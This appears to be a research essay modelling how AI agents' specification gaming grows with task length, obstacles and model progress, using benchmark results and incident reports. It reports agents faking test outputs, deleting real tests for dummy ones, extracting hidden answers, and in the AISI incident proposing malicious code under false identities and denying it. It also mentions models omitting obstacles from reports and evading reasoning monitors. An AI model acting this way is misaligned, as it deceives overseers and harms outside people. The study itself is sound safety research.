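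The late start is harder to explain by fixed differences between runs. An agent that hacks in nine games out of ten from the beginning would play its first three games cleanly in only one run in 1,000. If agents often play several games cleanly and then hack in nearly every game, something must change during the run. Fixed differences may still explain why agents never hack in some runs.

The simplest explanation is that the agent learns where the answer is. It has to explore to find the file in the first game, but can open it again with almost no exploring. In one published reasoning trace, Gemini had used a decrypted file in the previous game and set out to check whether the same approach would work in the new one. This contagion may reflect knowledge of the shortcut more than a growing willingness to cheat. If so, it would spread to later work only where the same shortcut was available,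 which may be more likely in a week spent on one program with one set of tests than in a week of unrelated projects.

Alternatively, a third factor may build up during the run and cause both the first instance of gaming and the later ones. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes an internal signal in language models that tracks how badly a task is going. In coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, the signal rose in the turns before a model first edited the tests. The paper interprets this signal as pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no fixed level at which cheating starts, because runs begin from different baselines. One of its two tests of the Qwen model had only five runs with a hack, so the evidence there is thin. But if such pressure persists, an agent might game repeatedly because the task is still going badly rather than because it gamed before.

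Contagion affects the weekly risk less than heterogeneity does. It begins only after the first event, so it can't change the chance of a first event. The 13.8% from SWE-Marathon is a share of runs, so projecting it to a week gives 98% with or without contagion. Contagion matters only when we start from a count of events, because it concentrates the same number of events in fewer runs.

What a company should do about gaming depends on why it is concentrated in a minority of runs. If one gaming event leads to many, stopping a run at its first shortcut would prevent most of the later ones. If the model was risky all along, restarting it on the same task would probably produce the same behaviour again.

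### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Unwanted behaviour can cluster in a small share of runs. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which agents attempting a cyber-security challenge took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of those runs.

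If 19 independent actions fell at random across 122 equally risky runs, we would expect them to touch about 18 runs:

122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) ≈ 17.7

Chance would put them in 10 runs or fewer less than once in a million times, so the actions clearly clustered.

Differences between models explain only a small part of this clustering, and most of it lies between runs of the same model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If each model's actions were scattered at random over its own runs, we would expect about 16 affected runs, but there were 10. For Mythos 5 alone we would expect 14, but there were nine, which chance would produce only about once in 3,000 times.

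The actions within a run were often parts of one plan. AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from one agent's sustained effort and were not separate incidents. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious case on his weblog. The agent searched for code related to its challenge and found a public software project that it seems to have wrongly believed was part of the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, and its later actions would have made no sense without that proposal. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities, and when someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, it denied this and used a second false account to back up the denial.

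This is a kind of contagion, since the first action created the need for others, but it differs from a tendency to start new, unrelated shortcuts. Because the actions belong to one plan, the number of events depends heavily on how finely someone divides it. If AISI had counted each connected effort once, much of the clustering might have disappeared.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Some of the affected runs may have been risky only because of what an earlier run had left behind.

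Runs of the same model also differed. AISI used two versions of the challenge, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the permitted limits. These differences would produce clustering within a single model even if no action ever led to another. AISI's account doesn't identify which runs had the faulty instructions, so we can't calculate how much they contributed.

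Not all 19 actions were gaming, either. Trying to reach the challenge's hidden data through a real company's software could count as attempted gaming, because it pursues the literal goal by a route the testers didn't intend. Editing earlier messages to make them look harmless, or inviting other agents to collaborate, is better described as deception or as acting outside the permitted scope. The filters were off and the sample was small, so the 10 affected runs out of 122 don't establish a rate for ordinary use. The incident is more useful as a warning against using the total number of events to estimate how many runs contain gaming.

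### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers could use the SWE-Marathon logs, released by Desai and colleagues, to investigate why gaming clusters. The logs contain 260 groups of five runs, and every run in a group has the same model, software and task. If differences between models and tasks explain most of the clustering, gaming should recur in the same groups, and earlier gaming in a run should add little to a prediction of whether more will follow. If gaming is scattered across groups but repeats within single runs, contagion becomes a more likely explanation.

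This analysis needs the time of every gaming event, whereas the published rates only record whether a run contained one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to handle such data for a different event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its task. Agents that never make the claim within 20 steps stay in the analysis as clean up to that point. The paper then estimates

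log(h / (1 − h)) = α + Xβ

where h is the hazard at a given step, α takes a separate value for each step, and X describes the model and the test conditions. For gaming, one could add a term for whether the run already contains an event. The values of α would show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run, β would capture differences between models and tasks, and the added term would measure how much an earlier event raises the risk.

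Even then, some lasting feature of a single run could look like contagion. For example, an agent might choose a poor design in its first hour that causes repeated difficulties later. An experiment could rule this out by copying a run at its first gaming event and continuing it in two versions. One would continue as normal, and in the other the researchers would undo the shortcut and remove it from the agent's memory, leaving everything else unchanged. If gaming is contagious, the second version should have less of it. If heterogeneity is the explanation, both versions should have about the same amount.

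Such an experiment would need a reliable way to count hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method of planted shortcuts from text games to realistic programming and command-line tasks, so that software can detect each hack without a judge's opinion. They also released all of their agents' logs. Planted shortcuts would also let researchers test what an agent carries forward from its first hack. If they moved the answer file after each hack, an agent that had only learned the file's location would have to start searching again, while an agent that had become more willing to cheat would probably look for the file straight away.

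## The view that obstacles cause gaming, not hours

On this view, agents game when the honest route becomes harder than a shortcut, so the risk depends on how many obstacles a task contains. An obstacle is a point where honest progress is blocked, takes a lot of effort or can't be checked. An agent repairing one badly broken program may meet several obstacles in its first hour, while an agent that spends a week converting thousands of similar files may never meet a problem that it can't solve honestly. The repair would then be the riskier job, even though it is much shorter.

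Suppose a task holds m obstacles and the agent has the same independent chance q of gaming at each one. Then

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With 20 obstacles, the chance is 18% if q is 1% and 46% if q is 3%. These numbers are only illustrations. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so if a run takes ten times as long but still has only 20 obstacles, the chance stays the same. If the longer run has 200 obstacles, the chance rises to 87% if q is 1% and to more than 99% if q is 3%.

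The hazard is therefore close to zero during routine work and jumps at each obstacle, as in the earlier example of 9,900 safe steps and 100 risky ones.

### A jump at the fifth step

Thaman built a benchmark that can test part of this idea. It covers four kinds of work, each with six steps: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through computer logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Agents did the steps separately or in chains, where each step needs the files that the previous one produced. In the log chain, for example, the agent finds the period when a service malfunctioned, extracts the identifiers of requests from that period, and matches them to records stored elsewhere.

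Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. It jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. If every step carried the same risk of gaming, the rate would have climbed steadily. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the grader judges by criteria the agent can't see. In the first four, the agent can check its own work, for instance by counting records or validating a format. In the data pipeline, the fifth step is to report how well a model performs on hidden data.

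This evidence is thin. Each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains per length. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five chains, and the paper's list of main statistical tests doesn't include chain length.

The explanation also predicts a further rise at length six, because the sixth step has hidden checks too. If the fifth step accounted for the whole 8.1% and the sixth were equally risky, the rate would reach about 16%, but it didn't rise. That could be chance, since the difference is only about five chains, or the same runs may have gamed at both steps.

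Thaman also chained much simpler tasks, such as validating email addresses and comparing version numbers. Gaming again rose with chain length, though only to 2.3% at length five. An agent can check most of these steps, so this result looks more like an effect of length than of obstacles.

### Harder work with the same shortcuts

A comparison of standard and hard tasks gives the obstacle view better support. Thaman made hard versions of every step by making the data two to ten times larger, tightening time and memory limits, and adding misleading files and hidden checks, while keeping the same shortcuts available. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, nine of which appear below.

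| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, projected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

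Outside the chains, each model attempted 40 task instances, ten from each kind of work. The overall increase is statistically significant, and 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. The increases for models that started near zero are not individually significant. We can't conclude from these figures alone that Claude Opus 4.5 games more on hard tasks, because its measured rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Small differences between models, such as 0.6% versus 0.9%, are not meaningful.

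The hard tasks were also longer. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard tasks. The last column of the table shows what we would expect if difficulty had no effect and each tool call carried a constant hazard. This projection is rough because it applies the same two medians to every model.

For o3, length alone predicts 21.4%, slightly more than the 19.6% Thaman observed. The projection is also close for the other models that started above 3%, so their results don't favour obstacles over length. But all six models that started below 1% gamed more on hard tasks than length predicts. Difficulty may matter most for models that rarely game easy tasks, although the small numbers make this tentative. All the models are from 2024 and 2025.

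A test is more informative if the work gets harder without getting longer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes an experiment that comes close. Five models played three games at five levels of difficulty, with a hidden answer file and a bug in the game's code available as shortcuts. To make Wordle harder, the researchers cut the number of guesses from six to two, which also shortened the game. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, they raised the number of discs from three to seven, which increased the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127.

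Gaming increased with difficulty for most models and games. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model noted how few attempts it had and found that the program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this to reveal the answer. The rates are imprecise because each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs. With a true rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. A game with fewer guesses also doesn't guarantee a shorter run, because agents could look through files without using a guess.

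The same paper varied how hard the shortcut was to use. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where to find the answer file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and stored deep among other folders. Gaming fell as the shortcut became harder to use. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when told where it was, and in none at the harder levels. An agent's choice seems to depend on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut, not on the task's difficulty alone.

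*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found less gaming on larger datasets. The paper links this to legitimate patterns being easier to learn from more data. Larger datasets usually take longer to process, so longer tasks may have involved less gaming here. But agents took a shortcut more often when it remained the easiest way to a high score.

### Tasks with no honest solution

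The extreme case is an obstacle that no honest work can overcome. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such obstacles by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct output was 2, for example, the test might require 3. They told agents to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so an agent could pass only by gaming the task.

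OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks in large software projects when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. The agent had more tools in the large projects, so project size may not explain the whole difference. But the low rate on the puzzles shows that an impossible task doesn't always lead to gaming.

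*BAITBENCH* also includes a task whose data contain no legitimate pattern to learn, and its judges classified only 16.3% of the submissions as gaming. Agents often read the hidden answers during this task, but the judges counted a submission as gaming only if the final solution contained the leak. The rate of attempts, as defined here, was therefore probably higher.

Agents can game much less often when they have an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person and end the run, GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the earlier illustration, 20 obstacles with a 1% chance of gaming at each gave an 18% risk for the whole run. Adding one more obstacle with a 54% chance would raise that risk to 62%. If the option to stop reduced the chance at that obstacle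 to 9%, the risk for the whole run would be 26%. Counting obstacles can therefore be misleading when a few are much riskier than the rest.

It also matters whether we count distinct problems or failed attempts. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average gaming rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If each of ten submissions had an independent 33% chance of gaming, 98% of runs would have contained it. Agents that don't game when they first meet an obstacle seem much less likely to do so when they meet it again.

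Repeated failure may still add some pressure. *Breaking Bad* tested whether its internal signal for a task going badly responds to failures or to time. The researchers showed three models a failed test, followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the seconds the test had taken. The signal rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds. This fits the obstacle view, although reading a larger number of seconds is very different from working for days.

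A high signal doesn't always lead to gaming. Among Qwen's honest runs, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs gamed, and in GPT-OSS the signal was about as high in honest failures as in runs with gaming. Artificially reducing the signal on one impossible task cut Qwen's rate of gaming from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. The chance q therefore depends on how a model responds to failure as well as on the obstacle. Thaman's comparison of two sibling models suggests that training may affect it too.

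### Where agents gave up in SWE-Marathon

A C compiler run in SWE-Marathon is an example of an agent meeting an obstacle in a long project. GPT-5.5 had to build a compiler that passed several collections of tests. Desai and colleagues report that around step 513 it abandoned the language features that one difficult collection required and switched to faking the test outputs.

Other agents switched to gaming at very different times, so the 500 or so steps before the switch are weak evidence that long work made the agent less honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rebuild Kubernetes, a large program for managing groups of servers. After about 25 steps, it decided that doing the job honestly was infeasible. It wrote a script to erase the real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones, just over the 3,000 passes that the grader required. Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work on a program that runs WebAssembly,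 a low-level code format for browsers. But by step 1,505, it was planning to recognise the test files that it should reject instead of writing a general checker.

In all three runs, the agent switched when it faced a large or difficult piece of work. We can't infer from these examples how often that happens, because Desai and colleagues chose them to illustrate gaming. No configuration solved more than 30% of the benchmark's tasks, so most agents must have hit serious obstacles, but agents attempted gaming in only 13.8% of runs.

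Obstacles also seem to lead to gaming only when agents can see a shortcut. Desai and colleagues classified the causes of 526 failed runs. Gaming was the main cause in 25 of the 61 failures on a task to build a programming tool for Java, but in none of the 61 failures on a task to match networks of interacting proteins. Agents often ran out of time on both tasks. The researchers attribute the gaming on the Java task to a grading system that agents could find and probe. That explanation fits Thaman's finding that closing off shortcuts sharply reduced gaming.

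### Why length still predicts the risk

Someone who measures risk by time can accept most of this evidence and reply that longer tasks usually contain more obstacles. Suppose that obstacles arrive at an average rate of r per hour, at random times. The chance of gaming within t hours is then

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rqt)

This is the constant-hazard formula again, with a hazard of r times q per hour. With one obstacle every eight hours on average and a q of 3%, the chance of gaming at least once in a week is 47%. A company that knows only how long its agents work could still make good forecasts if its future tasks contain about as many obstacles per hour as its past ones. *Breaking Bad* likewise concludes that cheating becomes more likely the longer an agent works on a difficult task where failures accumulate.

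Length may also create obstacles. A program usually becomes harder to change as it grows, and a poor design choice on the first day can block progress on the fourth. Obstacles also make runs longer, because an agent that gets stuck takes more time to finish. Long runs could therefore contain more gaming even if running time had no direct effect on it.

The two views lead to different forecasts when the number of obstacles per hour changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each SWE-Marathon project had five obstacles. The 13.8% rate of attempts would then imply a q of about 2.9%. An agent that completed 28 projects in a week would meet 140 obstacles and have a 98% chance of attempting a shortcut, the same as in the earlier projection. An agent that spent the week on one project, perhaps because its programs took days to run, would still have a 13.8% chance.

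The obstacle view risks becoming circular, because its supporters could say there was an obstacle wherever an agent gamed the task. In Thaman's log search, for example, the shortcut took less work than the honest route, but o3 wasn't stuck. If every task with an easier shortcut counts as having an obstacle, the view predicts much less. Researchers therefore need to identify obstacles before the run, for example by measuring how often an agent fails a step when no shortcut is available.

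### Varying length and obstacles separately

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents short and long versions of a task, each with either few or many obstacles. Researchers could lengthen the task with routine steps that the agent can easily verify, and add obstacles such as hidden checks or contradictory tests. Every version would need to offer the same shortcuts. Placing the obstacles at random points would keep their number from being correlated with how late in the run they occur.

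The table shows what each view predicts for four kinds of run, assuming q is 3% or the hazard is about 6 in 10,000 per step. I chose these values so that the views agree in two of the four cases.

| Run | If only obstacles matter | If only length matters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, 2 obstacles | 6% | 6% |
| 100 steps, 20 obstacles | 46% | 6% |
| 1,000 steps, 2 obstacles | 6% | 46% |
| 1,000 steps, 20 obstacles | 46% | 46% |

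Comparing only the top and bottom rows would not show whether length or obstacles cause gaming, because both increase together. Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks has this problem. The two middle rows would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Both explanations could also be partly right. Researchers could then estimate

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−(aL + bm))

where L is the number of steps, a is the hazard that each step adds, and b is the extra hazard from each obstacle. If a were close to zero, a week of routine work would carry little risk. If a were substantial, even a task without obstacles would become risky once it was long enough.

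About 25 runs of each kind would usually be enough to tell a 6% rate from a 46% rate. For a safer model with rates of 0.5% and 3%, researchers would need more than 400 runs of each kind.

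## The view that agents improve faster than their tasks lengthen

The projections so far treat the agent as fixed, but developers release new models every few months. If each new model games less per hour of work than the last, a week-long run two years from now could be safer than a day-long run today. This view is right only if gaming per hour falls at least as fast as tasks get longer.

### A race between two rates

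Suppose that the gaming hazard is constant within a run. An agent with a hazard of g per hour has a cumulative hazard of gL on a task of L hours. If tasks double in length every d months and the hazard per hour halves every r months, then after t months

cumulative hazard = g₀L₀ × 2^(t/d − t/r)

where g₀ and L₀ are the starting values. The exponent is zero only if r equals d, so the risk per task stays flat only if the gaming rate halves as fast as task length doubles. If the rate halves more slowly, the risk keeps rising even though each new model is safer per hour.

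For example, suppose the risk of gaming is 1% per task today, tasks become eight times as long each year, and the hourly rate of gaming halves each year. The cumulative hazard per task then quadruples every year. The risk per task is about 4% after one year, 15% after two and 47% after three.

The table shows how much the risk depends on how fast tasks lengthen. The last two columns again start from a 1% risk and assume that the gaming rate halves every year.

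| Time for task length to double | Fall in gaming rate needed each year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 3.4% | 11% |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 3.9% | 15% |

Agents need to improve less to offset longer tasks if the hazard of gaming falls during a run. With the Weibull shape of 0.6 that Ord gives for task failure, an eightfold increase in length multiplies the cumulative hazard by only 3.5. If obstacles cause gaming, the risk depends on the number of obstacles per task rather than its length, so agents need no improvement to offset a longer task with no extra obstacles.

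For a run fixed at 168 hours of agent time, any fall in the hazard per hour reduces the risk. The pooled SWE-Marathon rate projected to a 98% chance of attempted gaming in a week. Reducing that to 1% would require a hazard about 410 times lower, which would take almost three years if the hazard halved every four months, or almost nine if it halved once a year. For Claude Opus 4.7, the projected weekly chance of shipped gaming was 13%, and reducing that to 1% would take about 15 months at the faster rate or just under four years at the slower one.

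### How fast tasks are getting longer

In 2025, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR released its larger task suite in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. Growth may have been faster still in early 2026. Cotra notes that the leading horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean doubling every two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that there may have been almost no growth.

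Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, also gives a doubling time of about four months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, these rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

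Anthropic's models may be improving faster than they used to. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If horizons follow the index, their doubling time would have fallen by nearly half. Naam thinks much of this acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

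Naam also argues that benchmark horizons are weak evidence about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The usual extrapolation from the index gives horizons 33 to 41 times longer. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

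OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of this view. Between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours. If the hazard is constant, both changes imply that failures per hour fell by about half in seven months, equivalent to about a threefold drop per year. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved, so some of the change may not be due to the models.

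A slower rise in ability doesn't necessarily make it easier for agents to improve faster than their tasks lengthen, because people can assign tasks longer than agents can reliably finish. If the gaming rate fell threefold each year, as failures did at OpenAI, while companies made tasks eight times longer each year, a 1% risk per task would still rise to nearly 7% in two years.

Agents are also doing more work. Agent use at OpenAI has risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent days per researcher per day. Even if the gaming rate per hour halved over the same period, the expected number of gaming events per researcher would be more than five times as high.

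### Gaming as a share of failures

A longer time horizon implies fewer failures per hour of human work. If the hazard is constant, the failure rate per hour is about 0.69 divided by the 50% horizon, so it halves whenever the horizon doubles. If tasks lengthen in step with the horizon, the two effects cancel, and an agent that failed half of its tasks before will still fail half.

Gaming follows the same path only if it remains the same share of failures. Count every gamed run as a failure, as METR usually does, and let s be the share of the failure hazard that comes from gaming. Then

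gaming rate per hour = 0.69 × s / (50% horizon)

On a task as long as the horizon, the chance of at least one gaming event is 1 − 2^(−s), where s is the share of failures that are gaming. This is about 7% if s is 10% and 29% if s is 50%, whether the horizon is one hour or one month. But if the horizon grows eightfold while s grows from 5% to 40%, the gaming rate per hour stays the same.

The share could plausibly rise or fall as agents improve. A more capable agent gets stuck less often, so it has fewer reasons to game. But it may also be better at finding shortcuts, and shortcuts are most useful on the tasks it still can't do honestly.

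Thaman's benchmark lets us compare successive models from the same developer on the same tasks. A run can count as both successful and gamed.

| Model, in order of release | Success | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |

Success rates rose from each model to the next for both developers. Gaming rose thirteenfold between GPT-4o and o3, and at Anthropic it rose more than sixfold before falling to zero. Better performance therefore doesn't reliably reduce gaming. The most capable models from the two developers had nearly the same success rate, but one gamed often and the other not at all, so developers may have considerable control over how much their models game.

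The score of zero is the optimists' best evidence from 2025 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored zero. But both models gamed some of the harder versions of these tasks, and Thaman's runs lasted at most 15 minutes. The experiment would probably have missed a true gaming rate of 0.1% per run. If that rate held for every 15 minutes of a week, an agent would have a 49% chance of gaming at least once.

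### Closing off shortcuts

People can also reduce gaming without changing the model. Thaman ran the same agents in a hardened environment, where the grader checked each step explicitly, intermediate outputs varied at random, agents could read fewer files, and stricter rules protected the grading process. For example, these rules gave no credit for output in the wrong format and stopped agents from writing to the files that determined their score.

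Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so honest work didn't seem to become harder. The rules protecting the grading process cut gaming by 41.5% on their own, and restricting file access cut it by 36.9%.

Thaman designed the original environment to resemble common practice, including that of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark that keeps test files where agents can read them. Its weaknesses were therefore not unusual, and many companies could probably achieve a similar reduction at little cost.

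But the reduction is about eightfold, so hardening once would offset about one year of growth if task length doubles every four months, or 21 months if it doubles every seven. Developers would then need another eightfold reduction, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. A week-long project is also harder to protect than a short test, because the agent has more files and tools to work with and the person setting the task has to anticipate more shortcuts.

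### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the strongest evidence against steady improvement. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR later revised or removed some tasks that were easy to game, but it still detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model on the same agent software.

METR found that in one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

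The amount of cheating made it impossible to settle on one time horizon:

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. If an agent attempts a 40-hour task ten times, it might solve the task honestly in three runs, cheat in four and fail honestly in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same runs would therefore give a 50% horizon below 40 hours, exactly 40 hours or above 40 hours, respectively.

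Counting cheating as a failure measures how often the agent did the task as intended, but the agent might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting it as a success measures how often the agent got past the grader. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR doubted that the model was much more capable than its leading competitors.

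METR's post doesn't give the cheating rate, but we can estimate it roughly from the gap between the two time horizons. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% success rate on 11.3-hour tasks. If cheating counts as success, its horizon is 270 hours, and METR's curve gives a success rate of about 96% on the same tasks, assuming a slope of 1, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The difference suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in about 46% of runs at that length. A slope half as steep would give 33%. Under both assumptions, cheating would account for about two thirds or more of the failures. The horizons are so uncertain that these estimates only indicate the rough scale of the problem.

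A comparison with another model also suggests that the share of failures due to gaming can grow. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. The two models therefore failed about equally often per hour of human work. If METR tested both on the same agent software, gaming must have caused a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more.

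### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has compared several generations of models by replaying real coding tasks from its staff with a new model. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action in about 1 in 400 tasks that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, a much higher rate than GPT-5.5's. These actions include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results, so the figure covers more than specification gaming.

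OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again forecasts misbehaviour from a replay of internal coding work. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the previous model. If the warnings cover the same behaviour as before, that would be about 1 in 800 tasks. Astra came out in September, less than three months after METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate would have halved in less time than task length takes to double.

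OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test in response to one incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A model could learn to avoid that kind of overstepping and still take other shortcuts.

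The improvement didn't clearly continue with the GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows as models become more capable. If tasks are getting longer, that supports his argument, since a flat gaming rate per hour then means a rising risk per task.

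Across these four generations, misbehaviour rose, fell and then stayed about the same, rather than declining steadily. The replay results can't be used to estimate a halving time for gaming because they combine gaming with other misbehaviour and don't report rates by task length.

A fall in detected gaming could also mean models have become better at hiding it. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

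## The view that the worst event matters more than the number of events

On this view, most gaming events do little harm and a few do a great deal, so the chance of at least one event is the wrong way to summarize the risk of a week-long run. A falling rate of gaming would not be very reassuring if the remaining events did more damage. Suppose one agent fakes a test result in 98 runs out of 100, and each fake adds an hour of checking for its user. Another agent games in only one run out of 100, but it does so by breaking into another company's computers. The second agent is probably more dangerous.

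The number of events and their severity can also change independently. When OpenAI reviewed how it had trained an internal research model, it found that during one training run, the rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for AI incidents in general. It estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses from a single incident seem to have grown. In 2022, the best-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Neither case involved specification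 gaming, and Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Trout also has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

Severity has three parts here: harm (the money, time or data lost), reach (whether the effects spread beyond the task) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo them). The same act can be much more severe in one setting than in another. For example, a faked test result in a benchmark harms almost nobody, but one in software that hospitals already use could harm many people, some of them permanently. The calculations below reduce severity to a single number, such as the cost of repairing the damage.

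### How the largest event grows

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes heavy-tailed distributions as those in which rare extreme events dominate the total risk. The standard example is a power law:

chance that an event's severity exceeds x = (x/m)^(−α)

Here m is the smallest possible severity, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, an event four times as severe is eight times as rare. An exponential distribution has a much thinner tail, and its chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/s), where s is the average severity. The chance of an event at least ten times the average severity is about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential, but 1 in 164 under a power law with an α of 1.5 and the same average.

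*Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) gives a simple way to see how large the worst of n independent events will be. We would hardly expect to see an event whose chance is below 1/n, so the largest should be near the point where the chance equals 1/n. Solving for x gives

largest event ≈ m × n^(1/α) for the power law, and s × ln n for the exponential

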